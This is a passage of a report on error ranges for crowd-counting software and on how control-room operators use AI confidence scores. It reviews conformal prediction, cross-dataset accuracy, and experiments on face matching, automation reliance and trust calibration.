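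Conformal prediction starts from the known answers. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch* (2026) sets out the procedure for ambulance travel times, and it works the same way for crowds:

1. Set aside hand-counted pictures that played no part in training or choosing the model. These are the calibration set.
2. Run the model on each picture and record the size of the error.
3. Sort the errors. For a 90% interval with 99 pictures, take the 90th smallest.
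4. Add and subtract that error around each new estimate.

If the 90th smallest error is 70 people, an estimate of 460 becomes "390 to 530". The method doesn't assume that errors follow a bell curve, which helps because crowd-counting errors often don't. If errors follow a bell curve, the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, is about 1.25 times the average error. On the large NWPU collection, the network of Ranjan and colleagues had an average error of 78 people and a root-mean-square error of 448, so its counts for a few pictures must have been very far off.

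*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the guarantee that a new interval contains the true value with at least the stated probability, on average over all calibration sets and new cases. Because the guarantee is an average, an operator can still get less reliable ranges when the zone is fullest. For example, if half of a venue's pictures are quiet and half are busy, a margin of ±70 could cover every quiet picture and only 80% of the busy ones, and still be right 90% of the time.

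Developers commonly remedy this in one of two ways. They can train the model to predict a lower and an upper limit for each picture and use the calibration set to correct both, which gives wider ranges for harder pictures. Or they can calibrate separately for each group, as the ambulance paper does by call priority. A venue, for example, could use separate margins for day and night. However, *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that no method can guarantee 90% for every individual picture without further assumptions about the data.

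When the calibration set is small, the share of future intervals that will contain the right count depends heavily on which pictures happen to be in the set. This share is called the true coverage, and *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives its distribution. With 99 pictures and a target of 90%, its standard deviation is 3 percentage points, so a venue could easily get 85% or 95%. With 999 pictures, the standard deviation is about 1 point. With fewer than nine, the only valid 90% interval covers every possible count. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 999 of them provide far less information than 999 pictures from different days.

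The guarantee also requires the new pictures to come from the same mix of conditions as the calibration set. In two studies, researchers broke this condition by calibrating software on computer-generated images and testing it on real ones. The software estimates a spacecraft's position or orientation from a picture. In *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026), regions that were supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time would have had to be 1.2 to 13 times as large to do so on real images. At 13 times, a margin of 70 people would have to grow to 910.

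*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) found that the reliability of the error ranges depended on the stated level. On real images, the 95% ranges contained the truth about 97% of the time. At 80%, more than 40% of the images got a range that excluded the truth, with no sign of failure. A developer who tested only the 95% ranges would have thought the calibration was sound. Calibrating on images altered to resemble the real ones restored the coverage at stated levels up to 90%. Estimating a spacecraft's pose is only distantly similar to counting people, but the mathematics of the guarantee is the same.

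### A new camera, crowd or night scene

Average error on benchmarks has fallen considerably. On ShanghaiTech A, it fell from 110 people in 2016 to 68 in 2018 and 61.5 in 2020. These models were trained or adapted on pictures from the same collection they were tested on. For a venue that installs a finished product, the closest benchmark is one in which researchers train a model on one collection and test it on another.

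Chen and colleagues compare a dozen methods in this way. For each collection, the table shows the lowest error in their comparison and the error of the 2020 network of Ranjan and colleagues, which was trained on that collection. ShanghaiTech A consists mainly of internet images of dense crowds, ShanghaiTech B of street scenes in Shanghai, and UCF-QNRF of a wide variety of crowds.

| Trained on | Tested on | Average people per picture | Lowest average error without local training | Average error with local training |
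|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ShanghaiTech B | ShanghaiTech A | 501 | 97.5 | 61.5 |
| ShanghaiTech B | UCF-QNRF | 815 | 160.3 | 86 |
| ShanghaiTech A | ShanghaiTech B | 123 | 11.1 | 7.5 |
| ShanghaiTech A | UCF-QNRF | 815 | 108.0 | 86 |
| UCF-QNRF | ShanghaiTech A | 501 | 64.1 | 61.5 |
| UCF-QNRF | ShanghaiTech B | 123 | 10.9 | 7.5 |

*Parameter-Efficient Domain Adaption for CSI Crowd-Counting via Self-Supervised Learning with Adapter Modules* (2026) reports that a leading model's error rises by 200 to 300% when the model is trained on ShanghaiTech and applied to UCF-QNRF. The best recent methods in the table have errors only 4% to 86% higher than those of the locally trained network, and the increase is smallest for a model trained on varied pictures and applied to dense crowds. The variety of the training pictures may therefore matter more to a buyer than the choice of model.

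Chen and colleagues report two measures of counting error for each method but no intervals, so their results do not show how a range would fare on a new collection. Studies of other image tasks suggest that it would fare worse than the estimate. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), software that recognises handwritten digits had an average calibration error of 1.5 percentage points on the kinds of pictures it had learned from, and 16.2 on a new kind. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detectors, reports that their scores can become too high or too low when pictures differ from the training data, by amounts that vary with object size and position in the picture. Developers can't easily correct this without labelled pictures from the new setting.

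Recent work on confidence for density maps still does not give error ranges. *How Many, but How Sure?* (O'Reilly, Leontidis and Hanheide, 2026) presents a confidence measure for models that count several classes at once, such as people and vehicles. The measure is low where two classes compete for the same part of the picture. Using it to reduce doubtful counts lowered the error by up to 8% on pictures of flowers, but raised it by 0.87% in one test on VisDrone, a collection of drone images. The paper states that the measure is not a calibrated probability.

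It would help if a range at least widened in unfamiliar conditions, as model uncertainty should in principle. Ledda and colleagues left the question of whether ranges do this to future work. The inauguration panorama is a reason for caution, because changing the zoom multiplied the count by eleven, while the margin at the highest zoom was only about 10% of the total.

A venue can check its ranges by counting the people in its own pictures by hand, and it may not need many pictures to improve the estimates. Ranjan and colleagues adapted a network trained on UCF-QNRF to ShanghaiTech B. The average error was 13.2 people with no pictures from ShanghaiTech B, 9.4 with 50 chosen at random, 8.5 with 50 chosen because two versions of the network disagreed about them, and 7.5 with all 400.

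The difficult pictures that are best for training are unsuitable for calibration, because they would make the conformal margin too wide. Calibration requires a representative sample, so a venue needs a second set of pictures, chosen at random. This set needs enough pictures from each condition that matters, such as rain or darkness, because daytime pictures can't be used to determine the range at night.

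Dangerous crowding is the hardest condition to check because it is rare. At the base rate of 1 in 1,000 used earlier, a venue would have to count people by hand in about 99,000 random pictures to find 99 overcrowded ones. Checking only pictures with high estimates would save work, but it would miss the crowds that the software had most seriously undercounted.

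## Experiments with surveillance and face-matching tasks

An accurate range around a people count is useful only if it helps operators make better decisions, which only experiments with people can test. None of the closest experiments gave operators such a range. Their evidence comes from simulated control rooms and from face matching, where people judge whether two photographs show the same person while software gives them a score or a plain answer.

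### Simulated control rooms

Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore (2013), in *Semi-automated CCTV surveillance*, built a mock-up of software that helps CCTV operators detect and track targets, and varied how much information it gave people about the system's confidence. They measured how hard people felt they were working, how much they relied on the software, and how well they did on a simultaneous second task, which indicates how much mental capacity the main task leaves free. When the confidence information was reliable, perceived workload fell and spare capacity rose.

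This experiment comes closest to the operator's situation, but its main finding is about workload. Workload can fall because the operator sensibly checks only the doubtful outputs, or because the operator has stopped checking. Measuring workload doesn't show which of these happened. To show that confidence information improves decisions, researchers would have to count hits, misses and false alarms, with separate counts for cases where the software is wrong.

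An earlier paper on the same question, Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore (2009), *Automatic Components of Integrated CCTV Surveillance Systems*, found that reliable confidence information reduced operators' workload, but found no evidence that raising the software's accuracy changed it. A venue that wants to relieve its operators might therefore gain more from accurately showing them how uncertain the software is than from a slightly better model. However, the benefit depended on the confidence information being reliable, and the ranges from crowd-counting software are often unreliable.

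Scantracker, another surveillance aid, follows an operator's gaze and sends an alert when the operator neglects a camera, stares at one for too long or seems to be losing concentration. *Gaze-aware support for security surveillance* (Marois, Lafond and Tremblay, 2026) describes an earlier simulation with eight camera feeds, in which people who received these alerts spent less time searching but detected no more incidents than people without them. Marois and colleagues then took Scantracker to the control room of Quebec City airport, where four operators used it and six worked as usual. The researchers could not interfere with real security work, so they collected opinions and workload ratings instead of testing detection.

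*I spy with my AI* (2023) used a virtual-reality control room to test software that brings certain video streams to the front and draws rectangles around the targets it detects. Operators performed better with this help. Pupil measurements and the operators' own reports both indicated a lower mental load, whether the task was more or less demanding.

A highlight shows the operator where to look, but not how sure the software is. The operator may need only a glance to see that a highlight is wrong. A missing highlight is more dangerous, because if the software overlooks a packed passage, that stream stays in the background while others come forward. Suppose that operators without help notice 70% of dangerous crowds. With highlighting, they notice 95% of the crowds that the software detects and 40% of those that it misses. If the software detects nine crowds in ten, the overall rate rises to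 89.5%. An experiment that reports only this average would hide the fall from 70% to 40% for the crowds that the software misses.

Ameen, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Security Systems*, provide some evidence that help from software can increase errors. They asked 30 people, one group of whom had received a training session, to point out abnormal behaviour in a 20-minute video of a crowd. Everyone did this first without help and then, two weeks later, with software that detected such behaviour. With the software, untrained people were faster, found more of the abnormal behaviour and reported more trust and confidence, but they also made more mistakes. Trained people also found more with the software, without making more mistakes.

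The experiment was small, and the session with software always came second. Participants also seem to have watched the same video both times, so practice may explain some of the improvement, though it is less likely to explain the extra mistakes.

### A score or a plain answer

Face-matching software works much like a crowd alert. It calculates how similar two faces are, compares the score with a threshold and reports a match or a mismatch. Researchers can therefore show some people the score and others only the answer, much as a crowd-monitoring system can show an operator a range or only an alert. However, people can compare two faces by eye, while no operator can count 460 people at a glance. A similarity score near the threshold suggests that the answer is doubtful, but the score is not a probability.

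*Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of showing the software's output to Londoners recruited online. Participants judged 160 pairs of photographs, only 16 of which showed different people, because impostors are rare at real checkpoints. They rated each pair on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", saw the software's output, and rated the pair again. One group of 54 people saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, with the threshold at 0.5. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The software was right about every pair, and participants knew that it had been more than 99.9% accurate on similar tests.

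Both displays improved people's ability to tell matches from mismatches by about the same amount, but bias (the criterion, in signal detection theory) differed. People who saw only the plain answer were more likely to say "match", so they missed more impostors.

The score also helped people match their confidence to the software's certainty. Those who saw it moved strongly towards the software's answer when the score was far from the threshold and much less when it was close. People who saw only the answer moved by about the same amount on every pair, which left them relatively overconfident where the software was least certain. A good range around a crowd count should have the same effect, with operators relying on the count less when the range is wide.

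The difference in bias may not be due to the displays, because Mueller and colleagues tested them in consecutive experiments and did not assign people to them at random. The difference was already present in the first quarter of the pairs, so the groups may have differed from the start. A third group of 111 people, who worked without software, showed a bias between those of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from the group with the plain answer. The score may therefore have reduced a bias that rare mismatches cause even without software. In an older experiment that Mueller and colleagues cite, people missed a quarter of the mismatches when mismatches made up half of the pairs, and nearly half of the mismatches when they made up only 10%.

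Because the software made no errors, the experiment also cannot show whether a doubtful score helps people catch one. *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration* (Ng, 2024) came closer to testing this. In one of the thesis's experiments, 36 people judged whether pairs of faces showed the same person. Nearly all the pairs did, but about half were wrongly labelled "different". In one block of pairs, people also saw a dissimilarity score. When the label was right, they were correct 85% of the time with or without the score. When it was wrong, they were correct 55% of the time with the score and 57% without it. The score did not change how much they trusted the label either.

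This result doesn't show that disclosure is useless, because the scores gave little warning that the labels were wrong. Ng put the wrong labels on the matching pairs with the highest dissimilarity scores, so a high score tended to support the wrong label. Similarly, a crowd-counting system might display "300 people, give or take 20" when 500 are present. The mislabelled pairs were probably also harder to judge by eye, so the wrong labels may not account for the whole drop in accuracy.

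How scores are presented may also matter. Mueller and colleagues rescaled their scores to put the threshold in the middle, and explained the scale at the start. Ng gave participants brief instructions and a score on which lower numbers meant more similar faces. In a pilot study with 32 students, Ng showed such scores without any label, from an algorithm of only moderate accuracy, and the students became worse at telling matches from mismatches. The statistical test appears to count each student twice, so this is weak evidence of harm, but it doesn't support putting a raw score on an operator's screen.

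### When the software is wrong

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) directly measured how people respond to wrong advice in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. They showed 129 people 78 face pairs for two, five or ten seconds each. For each pair, participants gave an answer, saw the software's answer and then answered again. Participants knew the software was right 92.3% of the time. It made six errors, two for each viewing time, on pairs where its score was close to the threshold.

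The software raised participants' average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. They would have reached 92.3% by following it every time, so they must have rejected a lot of correct advice. They also accepted much of the wrong advice. On the pairs the software got wrong, participants' accuracy fell by 31% to 45% of its initial level, depending on the viewing time.

In a rough comparison based on the published totals, participants were only slightly more likely to accept good advice than bad. When they had answered wrongly and the software was right, they switched to its answer about half the time. When they had answered correctly and the software was wrong, they switched about 40% of the time. The software still helped overall because it was usually right. Participants switched to a correct answer 1,513 times and to a wrong one 138 times.

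People's confidence in their own first answer did affect switching. Those who had guessed switched on 30% of the pairs when the software was right and on 33% when it was wrong. Those who had felt certain switched on 6.7% in both cases.

Operators who rely on software when they are unsure will do badly if the software has trouble with the same cases, and it often does. Mueller and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 between people's similarity ratings and the software's scores for matching pairs. An operator who can't make out a crowd at dusk will probably rely on the software's count more than usual, when the count is less reliable. A range around the count that widens at dusk would be most useful then.

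Time pressure, which is normal in a control room, increased reliance on the software. Participants changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs after a two-second view and on 14.8% after ten seconds. Hua and colleagues expected people in a hurry to accept more of the software's errors too, but found no significant effect. With only two errors for each viewing time, they could easily have missed an effect.

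Unreliable software can also bias people's answers in a way that its own errors do not explain. In another of Ng's experiments, 100 people judged 40 face pairs, half of which were matches. One group had no software, one saw software labels that were always right, and one saw labels that were wrong on 12 pairs. All three groups were about equally good at telling matches from mismatches, but people with the unreliable labels said "match" more often than people without software. They were correct on 74% of the matches and 56% of the mismatches, compared with 67% and 64% for people without software.

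Six labels were wrong in each direction, so the errors did not simply push people towards "match". The group with perfect labels shifted the same way, though less and not significantly, and the overall difference between the groups only just reached significance. The presence of software may therefore matter more than its errors. At a border, a shift towards "match" lets more impostors through. These results do not show whether an unreliable crowd counter would make operators more or less likely to close a gate.

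Participants' trust did not reliably reflect the software's quality. Ng found no significant difference in trust between people whose labels were always right and people whose labels were wrong 30% of the time. In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, general trust in AI was unrelated to how much the software helped people. Trust in the software relative to self-confidence may be more informative. Hua and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people with higher relative trust were more accurate with the software's help. Almost half of those who distrusted the software at first said afterwards that it had helped them.

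That finding is encouraging when the software is accurate, but it does not mean venues should urge operators to trust their systems more. An operator who always follows software that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, but will catch none of its errors. The check is then pointless, even though the operator's accuracy has improved.

People combine their own judgement with the software's so poorly that it may be better to let a computer do it. Ng took the ratings of people who had worked without the algorithm and averaged them with the algorithm's scores. These averages were considerably more accurate than the answers of people who had seen perfect labels, although the algorithm alone was more accurate still. A control room could do the same by asking operators to judge how crowded a zone is before they see the count. This would take too long for routine monitoring,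 but it might be practical when the estimate is close to the limit.

### Which errors a human check catches

How well a human check works also depends on the kinds of errors the software makes. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) asked 801 untrained people to judge pairs of different faces that commercial software would accept as matches. The pairs came from four algorithms of similar accuracy and from three ranges of security setting. The software accepts between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people at the loosest settings, and between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million at the strictest.

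People wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the loosest settings and 21% of those from the strictest. A strict setting filters out the easy errors, so the few that remain involve people who look very alike. Edakoth and colleagues chose the most similar pairs in each range, so these rates are probably higher than a reviewer's average.

They warn that strict settings may increase risk where a human check is supposed to provide security. Reviewers do catch a smaller share of errors at strict settings, but fewer errors get through overall. In a million comparisons between different people, a setting that allows 1 false match in 1,000 produces about 1,000 false matches, and a setting that allows 1 in 100,000 produces about ten. If reviewers accept 8.5% of the first group and 21% of the second, about 85 errors remain at the looser setting and two at the stricter one. The danger is assuming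 that reviewers will catch the same share of errors after the software improves.

Reviewers also rejected a third of the true matches, so a human check can remove correct results as well as false ones. These matches were also difficult pairs, and nine of the twelve pairs each person saw were mismatches, which may have encouraged people to answer "different".

At the strictest settings, the share of false matches that people accepted also varied almost twofold between algorithms, although the algorithms were about equally accurate. Crowd counters could easily differ in the same way. An operator can see at once that a "crowd" on empty paving is false, but would struggle to notice that the software has missed 15% of the people in a packed passage. A venue choosing between two counters with the same average error should therefore also test which counter's errors its operators can spot more easily.

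Edakoth and colleagues showed people the photographs without the software's answer or score, so their results describe what people can detect when the software has not influenced them. Hua and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers who see "match" on the screen may catch fewer errors.

### Trained operators and lay participants

Most of these participants were members of the public, and professionals might handle wrong advice better. Ng tested this with 28 people who compare faces at work, most of them specialist facial examiners, and 28 others of similar age and the same mix of men and women. Everyone judged 40 pairs of faces before and after seeing a label, and half of the labels were wrong. The table shows their accuracy and their trust in the labels, rated from 0 to 100.

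| | Correct when label was right | Correct when label was wrong | Trust when label was right | Trust when label was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Professionals | 95.4% | 71.8% | 55 | 35 |
| Lay participants | 87.5% | 68.2% | 72 | 52 |

The professionals were significantly more accurate when the label was right, but not when it was wrong. They trusted the labels much less than lay participants did, but this did little to prevent errors. On matching pairs, professionals wrongly changed their answers 14.8% of the time, compared with 15.5% for lay participants. Both groups gave wrong labels lower trust ratings, so they had some sense that those labels were wrong. However, the software in the experiment was wrong half the time, far more often than any a border agency would buy, and participants' mistakes had no consequences.

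Working with faces does not guarantee skill at matching them. Mueller and colleagues cite studies in which passport officers, notaries and supermarket cashiers did no better on average than untrained people. In another study, German passport officers outperformed novices, but those with longer service tended to do worse. Initial training may therefore matter more than years in the job, which is consistent with Ameen and colleagues' experiment, where a single training session helped.

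Control-room operators may also have useful habits that lay participants lack. According to the University of Bristol's *'Waiting strategy' helps street camera operators to judge suspicious events*, CCTV operators may wait about two seconds before judging suspicious behaviour, which gives them time to take in more of the scene. In Hua and colleagues' hardest condition, people had only two seconds to look at the faces.

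Many operators are fairly new to the work. Marois and colleagues note that control rooms have high staff turnover, and the ten airport operators in their study averaged 2.3 years of experience. Results from lay participants may therefore be a reasonable guide to how a new operator would treat a count or an alert.

The rarity of real incidents is probably a more serious problem for applying these results. Marois and colleagues cite an estimate that an operator in a local police station might see one critical incident every four days. Participants in the face-matching experiments saw a mismatch or a wrong label at least every few minutes, so the experiments may underestimate the over-trust that long quiet periods encourage.

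## Experiments on confidence displays in other work

Researchers have studied confidence displays more thoroughly in tasks such as predicting incomes, solving puzzles and reading medical scans than in video surveillance. Most of these experiments show a confidence score for an answer that is either right or wrong, so their findings apply better to alerts than to people counts.

### Trust without better decisions

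In an early experiment, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, 2020) asked 72 people to predict incomes with help from an AI. When people could see the AI's confidence score, they relied on it more where the score was high and less where it was low. But their joint decisions with the AI were no more accurate, because people and the AI tended to be unsure about the same cases. When a low score led people to rely on their own judgement, that judgement tended to be weak too.

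A control-room operator may have more information to draw on. Suppose the software and the operator each judge 60% of doubtful scenes correctly. If a low confidence score only makes the operator prefer their own reading of the same picture, accuracy stays at 60%. The score helps if it makes them check a neighbouring camera and the second view raises their accuracy to 85%.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found a much larger benefit, but under favourable conditions. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. People answered each puzzle, saw an AI's advice labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice was right on ten puzzles. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label fitted the advice (high and right, or low and wrong), but by only 2 points when it did not (high and wrong, or low and right).

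Confidence labels in real software cannot separate correct answers from errors this well. Even in a calibrated system, errors made at 90% confidence carry the same label as correct answers. The 20-point gain therefore measures the benefit of an almost perfect warning.

The experiment also shows that admitting doubt can lead people to reject correct advice. When people had first answered wrongly and the AI was right, the odds of rejecting its advice were about six times the odds of accepting it with a low-confidence label, and about half with a high-confidence label. An operator might likewise dismiss a real crowd because the alert was labelled "possible". At the gate, where a 5% risk is enough to justify closing, a low-confidence alert can still require action.

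Fregosi and colleagues cite work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which people became more accurate when an AI's displayed confidence was higher than its actual confidence. Exaggerating confidence probably helps where people reject too much good advice, as they did in the face-matching experiments, but it also makes the AI's errors more persuasive.

### Learning what a score means

People might learn to correct for a badly calibrated score. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust* with 200 people, who each completed 50 trials. Each trial showed a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. People judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the score was the only useful clue.

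The AI was right half the time, and each person saw one of four kinds of score. The table shows how often people judged the AI correctly at the beginning and end.

| Type of score | Best rule for accepting the AI's answer | Correct in trials 1–10 | Correct in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | Score above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Score above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Score above 25% | 62% | 88% |
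| Reversed | Score below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People using the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. People had much more trouble with the reversed scores. In that group, 44% were still correct on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each other group.

A crowd display can show something close to reversed scores. In the Hajj videos described earlier, one model's count fell as the real crowd grew. An operator who expects a higher number to mean a denser crowd would have to learn the opposite.

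Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that has two quantities, baseline trust (b) and sensitivity to confidence (w). It uses log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero at a probability of 50%:

log odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log odds of displayed confidence

Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 believes every score exactly as shown. If w is zero, the person ignores the score, and if it is negative, the person treats a higher score as a sign that the answer is less likely to be right. On average, people started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so an answer scored at 50% seemed 65% likely to be right, and one scored at 80% seemed 83% likely.

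After each trial, people compare the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with the accuracy they expected:

change in b = learning rate × (outcome − perceived accuracy)

change in w = learning rate × (outcome − perceived accuracy) × log odds of displayed confidence

The learning rates differ between trust (b) and sensitivity (w), and between right and wrong answers. In the overconfident group, the rates after a wrong answer averaged 0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity. If an average person in this group sees the AI make a mistake at 80% confidence, b falls from 0.60 to 0.22 and w from 0.69 to 0.63. That person then judges the next answer scored at 80% to be 75% likely to be right, instead of 83%.

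By the end, baseline trust in this group had fallen to −1.9 and sensitivity had risen to about 2.8. An answer scored at 60% seemed to them only 32% likely to be right, down from 71%, while one scored at 80% seemed 88% likely. They had learned to discount middling scores without rejecting high ones. Among people with reversed scores, those who learned to read the score backwards ended with a sensitivity of −2.15. The others ended near zero, so they had stopped using the score.

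This was an easy setting for learning. In the standard group, the published score distributions imply that more than 99% of answers with a score of 70% were right, and that an ideal observer could have told right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time. Scores from crowd-monitoring software are unlikely to separate good outputs from bad ones as cleanly.

### When operators seldom learn the answer

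The learning rule updates b and w only when the operator learns the outcome. Without outcomes, both stay at their starting values, and the operator would continue to take an overconfident 80% as roughly 80%. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing, but they did not test this.

Control-room operators get feedback on only some outputs. When they open an alert and see an empty square, they know at once that it was false. But nobody counts the people to check a routine estimate of 460, and a missed crowd produces no alert to open. Operators can therefore learn that most alerts are false without learning how often the system misses a crowd.

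Operators also get useful feedback slowly. The estimate cited earlier for a local police station was one critical incident every four days, so an operator would need 200 days to see 50 incidents. Participants in the dot experiment completed 50 trials in about nine minutes. A venue could imitate the experiment with practice sessions on recorded clips, in which operators see a count and its range, judge whether the zone is over the limit, and then see the hand count.

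The effects of such training may not last. The experiment had only one session, and a correction learned for one version of the software becomes wrong when the supplier recalibrates it. The hand counts needed for training could also correct the displayed ranges directly, which seems better than asking each operator to correct them mentally. Practice would still help operators understand what a wide range looks like on their own cameras.

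### Effects on the operator's own confidence

A human check is most useful when operators know how far to trust their own judgment. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that an AI's confidence scores can disrupt people's sense of how reliable their own judgment is. They asked 270 people to predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant judged 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again, and rated their confidence in each answer. The AI was right 80% of the time and displayed an average confidence of 80.4%. People working alone were right about 64% of the time.

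While people worked with the AI, their average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's. Part of this shift remained after the AI was gone. The researchers found no significant difference between people who received the AI's advice, people who shared the decision with it and people who only watched it decide. An operator supervising an automatic system might therefore be affected too.

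People's accuracy did not change, so the shift made many people's confidence less realistic. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence took them further from their real accuracy. In the first stage, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but Li and colleagues found no significant correlation in the two later stages.

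Among people who received advice, those with less realistic confidence rejected correct advice more often and made somewhat less accurate final decisions. They also accepted wrong advice less often, so their lower accuracy came from trusting themselves too much.

Feedback weakened the shift in confidence. When people learned after each case whether they had been right, their final confidence did not differ significantly from their initial confidence, while people without feedback kept the shift. Control room operators mostly work without such feedback. Asking them to judge a scene before they see the software's output would probably not prevent the shift, because the participants also gave their own answer first.

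The experiment had no group that did all 120 cases without an AI, so some of the shift may come from practice, although practice did not improve accuracy. The task was also low-risk, and most participants started out with lower confidence than the AI displayed. An AI with lower confidence scores might make overconfident people more realistic.

### Stated and perceived probabilities

An operator may not treat a calibrated 16% as 16%. According to prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, use a standard formula for the perceived probability:

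w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, an estimate for people in the United States, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 16% feels like 22%. An operator who applied the gate's 4.8% threshold to the perceived risk would close the gate at a stated risk of about 1.5%.

Nizri and colleagues propose correcting for this by displaying a different number. To make a risk feel like 16%, the software would show a little over 9%. They tested the idea on two tasks. In one, 150 people saw the chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and could revise their decision after seeing how likely the borrower was to repay. Separate groups saw the model's original scores, calibrated scores, or corrected versions of either. A fifth group saw scores unrelated to the outcomes.

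Calibration alone changed neither people's stated trust nor how closely their actions followed the scores. When the researchers also applied the correction, people's actions followed the scores more closely in both tasks, but their stated trust still did not change.

Calibration may still matter. The original scores were off by an average of only 9 percentage points for rain and 6 for loans, so calibration did not change them much. The experiment also measured the correlation between scores and actions, which can be high even if people act at the wrong level of risk. An operator's actions could correlate perfectly with the displayed risk even if the operator always closed the gate far too early. Decisions that match the model more closely are also not necessarily better.

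The correction would be hard to justify in a control room. An operator who combined a displayed 9% with a steward's report would reach the wrong estimate, and an inquiry would ask why the software displayed 9% when it had calculated 16%. A safer design would compare the calculated probability with the agreed threshold and display the recommended action next to the range.

### Low scores and slower decisions

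*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports that professionals also respond to low confidence scores. In the experiment, 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, diagnosed breast ultrasound images, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and in later stages also with its probabilities. When the AI's highest probability was below 90%, they trusted and agreed with it less than when they saw no probability. They also took longer, apparently by about 50%.

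Taking more time over a doubtful diagnosis is sensible, but the confidence score may not have caused the delay. The AI probably gave low scores to harder images, which take longer to read anyway. Every clinician also went through the stages in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that high scores led to over-reliance and reduced diagnostic accuracy, but their figures only weakly support this. Accuracy was an estimated 1.5 percentage points lower with high scores and 8.7 points lower with low scores, yet the paper reports only the smaller difference as significant. For the other outcomes, the margins of error for high and low scores are nearly equal, so the paper has probably swapped the two significance values. If so, accuracy was reliably lower only on images with low scores.

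Longer reviews could add substantially to operators' workload. The more sensitive alert setting discussed earlier produces 2,093 alerts per 100,000 checks. Reviewing them at 20 seconds each takes 11.6 hours, and spending 50% longer on each would add 5.8 hours. A low-confidence warning is useful if it directs that extra time to a few alerts, but not if it appears on nearly all of them.

### Trust that grows with exposure

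Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, while operators use the same system for months. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) followed 50 people for three days. Each morning and evening, participants watched an eight-minute driving video presented as a ride in an automated vehicle. Coloured overlays marked the vehicles, people and signs the software detected, and icons showed whether it predicted that pedestrians would cross. Viewers could see the software's mistakes, such as flickering icons and a statue marked as a person, but the display gave no probabilities.

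Average trust in the vehicle rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.92 on the third. Participants also felt safer, and their mental workload did not change significantly.

The experiment cannot show that the extra trust was warranted. The software did not improve over the three days, and the videos contained no accidents, so viewers never learned how the vehicle would handle an emergency. Viewers may have trusted the vehicle too little at first or too much by the end. The experiment also had no group without the overlays, so trust may have risen simply because people got used to the rides.

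Jansen and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure helps people form realistic expectations. The written comments offer some support, since 10 of the 25 people who commented said that wrong or unstable overlays reduced their trust. But the increase in average trust is equally consistent with complacency. Similarly, an operator who has used a crowd counter through three quiet months has plenty of evidence that nothing has gone wrong but little about how the software performs in a dangerous crowd. To find out whether operators' trust is justified, a venue would have to compare it with the software's measured errors.

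### Ranges for quantities

Researchers have also tested prediction sets, which are similar to the range around a count and list several possible answers. For example, software that cannot identify an object might display "bowl, plate or basket".

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, compared sets of answers that grew as the software became less certain with sets that always contained three answers. Both kinds contained the right answer about equally often. People used them to recognise objects in photographs, identify emotions in online comments, and classify names in sentences. In all three tasks, people were more accurate with the sets of varying size, although they were not always faster than people without help.

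This is encouraging for ranges that widen when the software is unsure. However, the varying sets contained only 1.7 to 2.5 answers on average, so people also had fewer answers to choose from, and practically no choice when a set contained one answer. Cresswell and colleagues did not compare the sets with a single best answer, which would have been right 83% of the time for the photographs. The result therefore doesn't show that people would do better with "380 to 540" than with "460". Participants also saw the correct answer after every decision, which operators usually do not.

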